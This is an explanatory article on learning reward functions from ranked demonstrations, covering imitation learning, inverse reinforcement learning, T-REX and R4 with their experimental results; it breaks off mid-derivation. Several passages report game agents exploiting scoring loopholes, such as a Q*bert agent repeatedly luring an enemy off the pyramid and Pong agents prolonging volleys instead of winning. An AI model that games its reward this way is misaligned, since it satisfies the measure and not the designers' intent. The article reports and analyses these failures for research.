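# Learning reward functions from ranked demonstrations, and checking what was learned

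## Rewards, demonstrations and the limits of imitation

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers the goal of a task from human examples or judgements, so that no engineer has to write the goal as a formula. It is mostly used for reinforcement learning, where an agent, such as the program controlling a robot or a video game character, improves by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward. One form of reward learning uses ranked demonstrations. Someone records several attempts at a task and ranks them from worst to best, an algorithm fits a reward function that accounts for the ranking, and the agent then trains on that function. The agent can end up performing the task better than any of the demonstrations.

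Methods for learning rewards are needed because rewards are hard to write by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is unclear which function, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

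### The basic terms

When a robot arm must move its gripper to a target on a table, the *state* is the situation at one moment, made up of the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the target. If the arm has only a camera image, that partial view is an *observation*. An *action* is the controller's next output, here a set of motor torques. The action and the physics of the arm together produce the next state, and this repeats until the attempt ends. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt, a sequence of states or observations, with or without the actions. A *demonstration* is a trajectory given to the learner as an example, whether good or bad.

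A *reward function* attaches a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action. Suppose the arm earns 1 for every step its gripper spends at the target and 0 for every other step. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an arm that stays at the target for ever has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) uses this sum to show that an endless stream of rewards can have a finite total. An arm that needs five steps to reach the target has a return of about 5.9, and one that needs twenty has a return of about 1.2, so a faster reach has a higher return even though the reward function has no term for speed. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and at γ = 1 the return is a plain sum of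 the rewards, which is infinite for an arm that holds the target for ever.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, usually a neural network that maps a state to a probability for each action. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with the highest expected return. Researchers working on ranked demonstrations usually use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for this search. PPO runs the current policy, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and keeps each change to the policy small.

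Many of the experiments use Atari games, old console games that the agent plays from the images on the screen. Many others use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed bodies such as Hopper and Ant learn to move. Both come with a reward, which is the game score in Atari and a built-in formula in MuJoCo. Experimenters hide this reward from the learner and use it afterwards to evaluate the result. It stands in for the *true reward*, which expresses what the designer or demonstrator wants, as opposed to the *learned reward* that the algorithm fits.

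### Copying the actions

Suppose nobody has written a reward for the arm, but we have recordings of a person steering it to the target a few dozen times. The simplest way to use them is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to predict the action the person took in each recorded state. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no reward and no trial and error. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call it the dominant way to imitate from a fixed set of recordings.

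The best-known weakness of behavioral cloning is drift. The recordings cover only the states that the demonstrator visited. A cloned policy's small errors lead it to states outside the recordings, where the network's predictions get worse. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp that leaves the robot facing a scene it never saw in training. In the classical analysis, a policy that errs on a fraction ε of the demonstrator's states can lose return on the order of εH² over a task of H steps, because one early mistake can reduce the reward at every later step.

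Foster and colleagues proved that cloning with a logarithmic loss reduces that quadratic growth to linear when the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state and the learner applies one rule at every step. If the total reward also has a fixed ceiling however long the task lasts, the dependence on length disappears. In their experiments with a MuJoCo walker and the Atari game Beam Rider, longer tasks did not widen the gap between clone and expert.

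These theorems bound only the demonstrator's return minus the clone's, and Foster and colleagues explicitly allow the demonstrator to be any policy, optimal or not. If a person stops the gripper four centimetres short of the target, a perfect clone does too.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to infer the purpose behind a demonstrator's actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The agent then trains on that reward. A reward function has an advantage over a list of actions to copy because it can score states that the demonstrator never visited.

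Behaviour alone does not determine the reward function. If the reward function gives the arm 0 in every state, every trajectory has a return of 0, so the person's demonstrations count as optimal, but so does leaving the arm switched off. Ng and Russell use the term degeneracy for this problem, in which a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The all-zero function is the least useful of them. More or better demonstrations do not solve the problem, because the ambiguity remains even with perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

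An IRL algorithm therefore needs another rule for choosing among the candidate rewards. Ng and Russell suggested taking the reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. Later maximum-entropy methods use different mathematics but also look for a reward under which the demonstrator does well and other policies do badly. These rules resolve the ambiguity by treating the demonstrator as nearly optimal, which is reasonable for an expert but harmful when the demonstrator is clumsy. If the person always swings the arm through a needless detour, the algorithm will tend to favor a reward under which the detour is worth making.

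In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) analysed an idealised case in which IRL places no restriction on the reward function. They proved that reinforcement learning on the resulting reward returns a policy that visits state–action pairs exactly as often as the demonstrator does, so learning a reward first still reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour.

Their algorithm, GAIL, aims at the match directly. A second network, the discriminator D, learns to tell the agent's state–action pairs from the demonstrator's, while the policy trains by reinforcement learning to make the two indistinguishable. Apart from an optional term that encourages randomness in the policy, both networks work on the same quantity,

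E_agent[log D(s, a)] + E_demonstrator[log(1 − D(s, a))],

which the discriminator pushes up and the policy pushes down. With recordings of expert policies, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder MuJoCo tasks. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert, where cloning never got past 60%. It did not win everywhere: on Reacher, a simulated arm with much the same job as the one above, plain cloning needed fewer demonstrations.

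GAIL later became a standard baseline, including for learning from poor demonstrations. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained GAIL and BCO, a variant of cloning that works without recorded actions, on deliberately weak demonstrations. On three MuJoCo running tasks, both usually failed to beat the average demonstration. On eight Atari games, BCO fell below that average every time, and GAIL exceeded it only on Space Invaders. In Breakout, the demonstrations averaged 14.5 points, while BCO scored 13 and GAIL 0.28.

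The Atari results are weaker evidence than they seem that imitation cannot outperform the demonstrator. A score of 0.28 is far below the demonstrator's level, and Brown and colleagues cite earlier tests in which IRL methods failed on Atari even with near-optimal demonstrations. GAIL seems to perform poorly on these games in general. The MuJoCo results are stronger evidence because GAIL can match a good expert there, so it had a fair chance of outperforming a poor one.

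The older framework offers at least one way to outperform the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire proved in 2008 that a learner can be guaranteed to do so if it is told in advance which features of a situation raise the true reward and which lower it. For the arm, that would mean telling the algorithm that closeness to the target is good and collisions are bad. The guarantee depends on information that is not in the demonstrations, and on hand-designed features.

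### Explaining a ranking instead

A ranking is another kind of extra information, and it often takes less effort to provide. Brown and colleagues say that standard IRL looks for a reward that *justifies* the demonstrations, while their method, T-REX, looks for one that *explains* their ranking. Suppose the person records three attempts with the arm, which stop thirty, ten and four centimetres from the target, and ranks them from worst to best in that order. A reward that falls with distance explains the ranking because it gives the third attempt the highest return and the first the lowest. It also gives an even higher return to an attempt that touches the target, which nobody demonstrated. Correctly scoring behaviour that is better than any demonstration is called *extrapolation*, and it would let the agent outperform its teacher.

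The ranking rules out the all-zero reward, which gives all three attempts the same return. Many other rewards remain possible. If the better attempts were also faster, a reward for speed fits the ranking just as well as the intended one, and an agent trained on it might fling the gripper past the target.

Researchers were learning from rankings before they used deep learning to do it. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) developed the method in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* for swarm robotics, where a designer knows roughly what the swarm should do but can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate its part. The robot performed a policy, and the expert only had to rank it against earlier ones. An algorithm then estimated a return from the rankings, which the robot used to look for its next policy. To make this estimate, the algorithm grouped the robot's sensor and motor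 readings into clusters and took a weighted sum of the share of time each policy spent in each cluster, choosing the weights so that higher-ranked policies got higher totals. Akrour and colleagues tested this on a robot in a maze and on two robots that had to coordinate.

A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) had the algorithm pick the attempts whose ranking would be most useful, and a couple of dozen rankings were enough for two small simulated problems. That year, Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami used preference-based IRL, which likewise fits a reward to rankings, to control dialogue systems. According to Brown and colleagues, the preference-based methods of this period used rewards that were linear in hand-made features, and nobody had studied whether they extrapolated.

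Christiano and colleagues replaced the linear estimate with a deep neural network. A person watched pairs of one- or two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and said which was better, and the network learned to assign rewards whose sums predicted those answers. With 700 comparisons, agents trained on the learned reward nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents improved substantially on most of the seven games tested, but in Q\*bert they never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do repeated backflips, a task with no true reward to compare with, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

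### Judging before training or during it

In that system, a person compared clips of the agent's current behaviour as it learned, and the reward network changed in response. If the agent found a silly way to score well, that behaviour could turn up in the next clips and the person could mark it down.

With a fixed set of ranked demonstrations, the human work is finished before the agent starts training. Fitting the reward is then a classification problem that needs neither a simulator nor a robot, and nobody has to answer thousands of questions during training. The drawback is that nobody corrects the reward later. To outperform the demonstrations, the agent must behave differently from them, so the learned reward has to guide it through states that no human ranked.

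Christiano and colleagues tested training without later corrections, using simulated judgements gathered only at the beginning. The reward network captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised it behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to be interwoven with the agent's training. That may be too strong a conclusion for ranked demonstrations, which can range from hopeless attempts to fairly good ones, whereas the earliest clips come from an agent that can hardly play. Still, the mismatch between the behaviour used to fit a preference model and the behaviour the policy later produces is a real problem, and *PAWS* (2026) presents a method designed specifically to address it.

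When an agent trained on a learned reward does badly, the reward may be wrong or the training may have failed, and the agent's poor result under the true reward doesn't show which. Suppose the person has ranked the recordings, the algorithm has fitted a reward, and the arm, after training on it for a day, waves about beside the target without touching it. The learned reward may score waving above touching, in which case more training will only reinforce the waving. Or the reward may be sound and PPO may have failed to find the behaviour it favours, in which case new rankings would be wasted effort. Even a good result doesn't show that the reward is sound. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that an agent can do well while learning alongside its reward, although the same reward, once frozen, fails to train a new agent.

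## Fitting a reward to a ranking, and what it achieved

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) fits a neural network reward function to the ranking, then keeps it fixed while PPO trains a policy to maximise the reward. The demonstrations influence the policy only through this reward.

### From a ranking to a loss

T-REX takes as input a list of trajectories ranked from worst to best. It doesn't need the demonstrator's actions or a measure of how much better one trajectory is than another. Its network takes one state at a time (in Atari, a stack of four frames) and outputs a predicted reward r̂(s). Adding these rewards along a trajectory τ gives its predicted return Ĵ(τ).

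The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two predicted returns into a probability. If τⱼ is the better trajectory and τᵢ the worse one, the probability that the model assigns to the correct order is

P = exp Ĵ(τⱼ) / (exp Ĵ(τᵢ) + exp Ĵ(τⱼ)).

This is a logistic function of the difference Ĵ(τⱼ) − Ĵ(τᵢ), so equal returns give a probability of one half. The loss is the cross-entropy, summed over the pairs:

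L = − Σ log P.

The robot arm's two best attempts stopped four and ten centimetres from the target. Suppose the untrained network gives the better attempt a return of 2 and the worse one a return of 1. Then P = e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. The derivative of the loss is −0.269 with respect to the better attempt's return and +0.269 with respect to the worse one's. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so the next update raises the better attempt's return and lowers the worse one's.

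The size of the push depends on how wrong the network is. If the network had the two returns reversed, the loss would be 1.313 and the push 0.731. If it had them in the right order with a gap of 5, the push would be less than 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the network gets wrong or only just gets right.

The ranking doesn't show which moments made a trajectory good. Since a return is a sum of rewards, every state in the better trajectory gets the same upward push and every state in the worse one gets the same downward push. A state equally common in both gets no net push. Over many pairs, states more common in highly ranked trajectories end up with higher rewards. The network also gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so it can score a state that no demonstration reached.

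### Getting enough examples from twelve demonstrations

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations, which can be paired in 66 ways. That is very little data for a network that learns from images, so they trained on pairs of short clips and ranked each pair in the same order as the full trajectories the clips came from. They used 6,000 pairs per game, with clips of 50 to 100 observations. For the simulated robots, they used 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips.

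Some of these labels are wrong, because a good attempt can contain a bad stretch. In Atari, Brown and colleagues reduced the problem by starting the clip from the better trajectory no earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one. The network is therefore never trained to rate the opening of a good game above the end of a bad one. They found that this worked better than choosing clips at random, and suggested that it encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses. The rule builds in an assumption that later states are better. This suits Breakout, where the bricks disappear one by one, more than a game that returns to the same position after every point.

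In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on a reward learned from clips scored zero, so Brown and colleagues instead used 2,000 pairs of whole trajectories, keeping only every third to sixth frame.

They also masked the score and the number of lives on the screen in every game. If the score were visible, the network could rank the demonstrations by it, perhaps just by counting its digits, and learn nothing about the play. In some games they masked other indicators too, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest and the car's race position in Enduro.

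The ranking doesn't determine the scale of the reward, and PPO can be sensitive to scale. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues passed the network's output through a sigmoid function to keep it between 0 and 1. For the robots, they trained five networks on different random pairs to reduce overfitting, divided each network's output by its standard deviation, and used the average as the agent's reward.

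### Simulated robots

The first tests used three simulated MuJoCo robots: HalfCheetah, which has two legs and moves only in a plane; Hopper, which has one leg; and Ant, which has four. The goal was to move forward as fast as possible without falling. To make demonstrations of varying quality, Brown and colleagues briefly trained a PPO agent on the true reward, saved it at regular intervals and recorded one attempt from each saved version. They kept only the worst of these attempts and ranked them by true return. The table shows the distance travelled.

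| Task | Demonstrations used | Best demonstration | T-REX | PPO trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant | worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
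| Ant | worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

On HalfCheetah and Hopper, T-REX beat the best demonstration every time. When trained on the nine worst Hopper attempts, the agent went four times as far as the best of them and nearly as far as an agent trained on the true reward. Adding three better attempts reduced the distance to 10.1.

The HalfCheetah agents kept much of the style of their demonstrations. The worst attempts show the body crawling, and the agent trained on them crawled too, but faster. The learned reward encouraged forward progress, but it didn't lead the agent to the upright gait seen in the better attempts.

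The agent failed on the Ant task. With the 12 worst attempts, it technically beat its demonstrations but hardly moved. With 40 attempts, some of them fairly good, it covered less than a seventh of the best attempt's distance. The imitation method BCO reached 26.6 with the same data.

### Atari

Brown and colleagues made the Atari demonstrations in the same way, from versions of a PPO agent saved during training. They fitted a reward to each of two rankings of these demonstrations, one based on the true game score and the other made by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The table gives the resulting agents' average game scores and the share of pairs that the workers ordered correctly.

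| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by score | Workers' accuracy | T-REX, ranked by workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63.0% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88.1% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 79.6% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80.4% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 84.7% | 1,005 |

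When the demonstrations were ranked by true score, the agents beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four of them. The exception was Hero, in which the player explores a maze, blows up walls and rescues people. The agent scored zero in that game, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

An earlier system by Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with 3,400 comparisons collected while the agent trained. Its demonstrations were on average 38 times better than those given to T-REX. In the seven games where both systems have results, T-REX scored higher in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest and lower in the other four. The extra feedback and better demonstrations helped in some games, most obviously in Hero, where the earlier system scored 35,000. But T-REX did surprisingly well with 66 comparisons, all made before training.

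### Comparing predicted and true returns

Brown and colleagues also checked the learned reward separately from the agent. They collected trajectories of widely varying quality, including many far better than any demonstration, and plotted each one's predicted return against its true return. The points keep rising beyond the best demonstration if the reward extrapolates well, and flatten out or scatter there if it doesn't.

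Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders best support the method, because the learned reward kept rising as play improved and the agent then played better. This correlation was weaker for Ant than for the other two robots, which fits Ant's poor result. It was also weak for Hero, and Brown and colleagues blamed the failure there on poor extrapolation and the game's complexity.

Pong and Q\*bert count among the seven successes, but their plots also showed a weak correlation. In Pong, the network had overfitted to the weak demonstrations and gave higher returns to long games that neither side clearly won. Longer games are usually a sign of improvement in a bad player, but not in an agent good enough to win quickly. The agent's average score of −2 beat the best demonstration, but it was still a two-point loss. Taking later clips from better trajectories may have made the problem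 worse, though that is only a guess.

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while a snake called Coily chases them. The T-REX agent earned its very high score by repeatedly making Coily jump off the edge, a trick that no demonstration had shown. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found a similar trick in an agent trained directly on the game score. That agent jumped off the pyramid when the enemy was next to it, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life but gained enough points to earn a new one, so it could repeat the cycle indefinitely and had no reason to finish the level.

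The game score is therefore a poor measure of good play in Q\*bert. An agent can score tens of thousands of points through the loophole, so a high score is not evidence that the learned reward captured the purpose of the game or that it extrapolated. Without Q\*bert and Pong, five of the eight games are clear successes, which is still a good result for so little human input.

### Human players and human judges

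All of these demonstrations came from a program learning the game, and human beginners make different mistakes. Brown and colleagues also tried recordings of novice players from a public dataset, 12 per game, again ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best human in Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best human in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600), which, like Hero, are maze games in which the player has to balance several objectives.

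For the Mechanical Turk rankings, each worker read a short description of the game, watched two demonstrations side by side and picked the better one or answered "Not Sure". Brown and colleagues collected six answers for each pair and used the most common one. They dropped pairs that ended in a tie or "Not Sure", which left 54 to 59 of the 66 pairs. They regarded the accuracy of these rankings as a lower limit on how accurately people can rank demonstrations, since the workers had not played the games and some may have clicked at random.

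With these rankings, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Breakout, Beam Rider and Q\*bert it scored higher than with the true ranking, probably by chance. In Enduro, where the workers were right only 58.6% of the time, the agent's score fell from 587 to almost nothing. Label accuracy alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Beam Rider had the second-worst labels and its score didn't fall, while Pong's dropped to −13 with fairly good labels.

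### How many wrong comparisons are too many

To measure the effect of errors more carefully, Brown and colleagues took the ranking of the nine worst Hopper attempts and repeatedly swapped neighbours. T-REX tolerated about 15% wrong pairs, and performance then declined gradually. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), a paper on learning from unreliable preferences, cites a lower threshold from Sun and colleagues, who found that Bradley-Terry reward models degrade once more than 10% of the labels are wrong.

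No single threshold is likely to hold in general, because some errors do more damage than others. Swapping neighbours in the ranking mostly confuses attempts of similar quality, which should change the learned reward only a little. Confusing the best attempt with the worst would do far more harm.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) supports this up to a point. Its experiments used a vision-language model, an AI system that interprets images and text, to compare images from CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole. The smallest version of the model was wrong in 45.8% of its comparisons, barely better than chance. The agent still learned the task, reaching a return of −201, but with random errors at the same rate it failed completely, with a return of −2,237. Most of the model's mistakes involved images that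 looked alike, so the reward still separated a nearly upright pole from a fallen one.

Wrong labels on similar-looking pairs can still do harm. On a simulated cheetah, Li and colleagues mislabeled 30% of the pairs, choosing those whose predicted returns were closest at that stage of training. The agent's return was 182, against 473 with the same number of random errors. The reward model is least certain about these close pairs, and wrong labels on them can push its learning in the wrong direction. These agents also used a method designed to filter out bad labels, so the numbers don't transfer directly to T-REX.

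This may explain why T-REX did well in Beam Rider with 63% labeling accuracy, if the workers mostly confused demonstrations of similar quality. Brown and colleagues don't report which pairs the workers got wrong, so this remains a hypothesis.

### What the experiments leave open

Most of the results depend on rankings computed from the true score. These rankings contain no judging mistakes, and some reward is guaranteed to fit them perfectly, but the network still has to learn from the images what made one game score higher than another. The workers' rankings are the only ones in these experiments that came from people, and they were clearly worse for Enduro and Pong. Ranking the demonstrations by when the learning agent produced them also avoids using the true score.

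The Atari scores are also the best of three training runs, with 30 games played for each. PPO results vary a lot between runs, so the best of three can be well above a typical run. More importantly, Brown and colleagues needed the game score to identify the best run. Someone who uses T-REX because no score exists would have to choose among the three agents in some other way.

In the locomotion tasks, Brown and colleagues added the simulator's standard control penalty to the learned reward. This hand-written term subtracts reward for large forces at the joints. They checked that an agent trained on the penalty alone didn't learn to move forward, so the learned reward was necessary. The penalty could still have helped by discouraging violent movements that a flawed learned reward might have rewarded. The results show that an agent can learn a goal from a ranking when an engineer specifies some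 of the constraints.

*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) applied the loss unchanged to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from stored recordings without interacting with the environment. The method fits a reward to ranked trajectories, uses that reward to label all the recordings, and trains a policy on the labelled data. On ten of 12 locomotion datasets, the learned reward did about as well as the true reward or better. It did clearly worse on the other two, both of which involved a two-legged walker. Ranking 5% of the trajectories often worked as well as ranking all of them.

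That is encouraging, but the rankings again came from the true score. Sestini and colleagues also tried four shares of ranked trajectories, and their main results use whichever share did best on each dataset. Like picking the best of three runs, this has the drawback of requiring the true reward.

### Changes to the loss

The T-REX loss keeps falling as the gap between two predicted returns grows, even when their order is already right. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) constructed an example in which this leads to the wrong reward even though every comparison is correct.

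An agent chooses one of three actions, and only the first earns a true reward. One demonstrator always takes the first action. Two others almost always take the second action and very occasionally the first. A fourth always takes the third. Three comparisons rank each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth. The learned rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, so giving one action more means giving another less. Giving the second action more reward lowers the loss on two comparisons, while giving the first more lowers it substantially on only one. The loss is therefore lowest when the second action gets all the reward, and an agent trained on that reward never earns true reward.

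The example depends on nobody having compared the best demonstrator with the two mediocre ones. Adding those two comparisons shifts all the reward to the first action. A complete ranking of 12 demonstrations contains every such pair, so T-REX is less exposed to this problem than the example may suggest. The problem is more of a concern when people compare only some pairs, or when researchers discard the answers on which people disagreed. Kim and colleagues also fix the total reward, which T-REX doesn't.

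A ranking shows which of two trajectories is better, but not by how much. Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) addressed this with an earlier change to the loss, in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*. They generated trajectories by adding known amounts of random action to a cloned policy, and assumed that two policies with very different amounts of noise also have very different returns. They then added a second term to the usual ranking loss, which trains the network to represent trajectories similarly if they come from similar policies and differently if they don't.

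On HalfCheetah, this raised the agent's return from about 1,900 to 4,960. The benefit was smaller in most Atari games, and in Pong the agent did slightly better without the extra term. In Q\*bert the agent averaged 125,903 points, but it did so by exploiting a known loophole. The method also needs a measure of distance between the policies that produced the trajectories, which is easy to calculate when a program adds the noise but isn't available for a person's attempts.

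### Learning from ratings with R4

*R4* (Ranked Return Regression for RL) changes both the loss and the human judge's task. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) ask people to watch one trajectory at a time and rate it on a scale, such as 0 for bad, 1 for neutral and 2 for good. These ratings are ordinal, so only their order matters, and the step from 0 to 1 need not represent the same improvement as the step from 1 to 2.

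For each update, the algorithm draws one trajectory from every rating class. The reward network scores the states, and the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards to predict each trajectory's return. It then ranks the trajectories by predicted return, with 0 for the lowest. The loss is the mean squared difference between rank and rating.

Suppose three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the network's predicted returns rank them 0, 2 and 1. The best trajectory is ranked correctly but the other two are swapped, so the loss is ((0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²)/3 ≈ 0.67. The loss would be 0 if all three ranks matched the ratings.

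Ordinary ranks are hard to train on because a small change in a predicted return usually leaves the rank unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the network cannot learn from it. R4 instead uses soft ranks, which change smoothly with the returns. For example, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2, and their soft ranks could be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. A setting controls the trade-off between smoothness and accuracy.

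R4 differs from the T-REX loss mainly in giving no incentive to keep widening a gap when the order is right. RbRL, an earlier method for ratings, divides the range of possible returns into fixed bands and pulls every trajectory's return towards the middle of its band. This can exclude the true reward, because two trajectories with the same rating may well have different true returns. R4 instead lets returns vary within a rating class.

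Kharyal and colleagues proved that their loss is complete, meaning that every reward function that orders the rating classes correctly minimises it, and minimal, meaning that no other reward function does. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no mistakes, that the network can represent the person's true reward, and that the soft ranks are exact. They later relaxed the last assumption, so with four rating classes, for instance, each soft rank can be off by up to about 0.41.

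These guarantees mean only that R4 neither discards a reward that fits the ratings nor accepts one that doesn't. The remaining rewards may still differ greatly from each other, and any one of them may fail to extrapolate. The robot arm's misleading reward for speed, for example, would satisfy the theorem.

Kharyal and colleagues also analysed the effect of rating errors. The average loss is lowest when a trajectory's rank equals its expected rating. Individual mistakes therefore do little harm as long as better trajectories still get higher ratings on average. A consistent bias, such as a judge's preference for flashy but useless movements, would still produce the wrong order.

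In a test on balancing a double pendulum, R4 with 80% of its ratings wrong did about as well as RbRL with 10% wrong. However, each wrong rating was off by only one class, up or down with equal probability, so the errors largely cancel out. According to the analysis, R4 should be able to handle errors of this kind.

The first performance tests used a fixed set of trajectories, with ratings calculated from the true reward. R4 did better than RbRL on all three tasks, in either final performance or speed of learning. On HalfCheetah, agents trained on R4's reward reached an average return of 3,638, compared with 1,746 for RbRL.

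Further tests compared R4 with RbRL and three methods based on pairwise preferences, using simulated feedback collected while the agent trained. R4 had a significantly higher final return than all four in four of six tasks. The gap was clearest when a humanoid learned to stand, where R4 reached a return of 537 and none of the others got above about 30. On a four-legged runner, R4 was no better than RbRL. Each method received the same number of answers, but a preference requires watching two trajectories and a rating only one, so a person would have had to watch half as many for R4 as for the preference methods. None of these tests included T-REX.

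Eight people also rated clips of the simulated arm Reacher, of Hopper, or of both. Each person chose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns, and some put only one clip in a class. Even so, R4 trained on 100 ratings per person reached an average return of 1,410 on Hopper, compared with 724 for RbRL. The participants who filled in a workload questionnaire found the task easy, with an average of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. The sample is small, but the study is better evidence about human judgement than a ranking computed from the score.

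Kharyal and colleagues also measured how closely each learned reward matched the true reward in ranking the training trajectories, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. R4 had the best agreement on two of three tasks. On the third, a running cheetah, it reached only 0.60, while the three preference-based methods scored between 0.81 and 0.88. Yet the agents trained with R4 earned an average return of 748 on that task, against about 500 for the best of the others.

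## What a ranking reveals about the reward

Many rewards can fit the same ranking, including misleading ones such as the arm's reward for speed. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each comparison rules out a well-defined set of weights, so this is the easiest case in which to see how far a ranking narrows the choice.

### Comparisons as cuts

Let φ(s) be a list of numbers that describe the state s, called its *features*, and let the reward be w·φ(s), which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The return of a trajectory is then w·F, where F is the list of feature totals along it. If a judge prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, the weights must satisfy

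w·(F_A − F_B) > 0.

This is a *half-space constraint*. The weights that make the left side zero form a flat boundary through the origin, and the comparison rules out all weights on one side of it.

Suppose two features describe the arm, and their totals are the seconds the gripper spends near the target and the seconds it moves gently. Attempt A has totals of (3, 1), attempt B has (2, 2), and attempt C has (3, 0). Multiplying both weights by the same positive number never changes a ranking, so only the direction of w matters. Before we compare any attempts, w can point anywhere on a circle.

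If we know only that A is the best of the three, we have two constraints. A − B is (1, −1), so w₁ must be greater than w₂. A − C is (0, 1), so w₂ must be positive. Together they leave a 45-degree arc. If the judge also ranks B above C, the difference (−1, 2) means w₂ must be more than half of w₁, which leaves 18.4 degrees. A gentle second is then worth less than a second near the target, but more than half as much.

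*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) develops this idea into a theory of when rankings help. It defines the ambiguity of a reward as the volume of the set of weights w that satisfy the constraints, with the size of w limited to keep the volume finite. It proves that a total ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing the optimal policy alone. The ranking includes every constraint that puts the optimal policy above another, along with constraints among the other policies, and these extra constraints can shrink the volume but not enlarge it.

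The extra constraints can matter when the environment changes. In an example from the same paper, an agent has three actions and the demonstrator always takes the best one. A reward of 1 for the best outcome and 0 for the other two explains this behaviour perfectly, even if one of the two is far worse than the other. If the best outcome later becomes unavailable, this reward gives the agent no reason to avoid the worst, whereas a ranking of all three outcomes would have given it one.

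For a real task, however, nobody has a ranking of every policy, and the ranked demonstrations often don't include an optimal one. If the judge had ranked only B above C, that would have left half the circle, four times the arc left by knowing that A is best. A ranking of a few weak attempts can therefore narrow down the reward less than one excellent demonstration.

### A condition for beating the demonstrator

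Brown and colleagues also proved that the agent is guaranteed to beat the demonstrator if

J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_F + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ).

Here J is the expected return under the true reward, π\* is the best policy, and J(D) is the average return of the demonstrations. The left side is therefore how much the demonstrator could improve.

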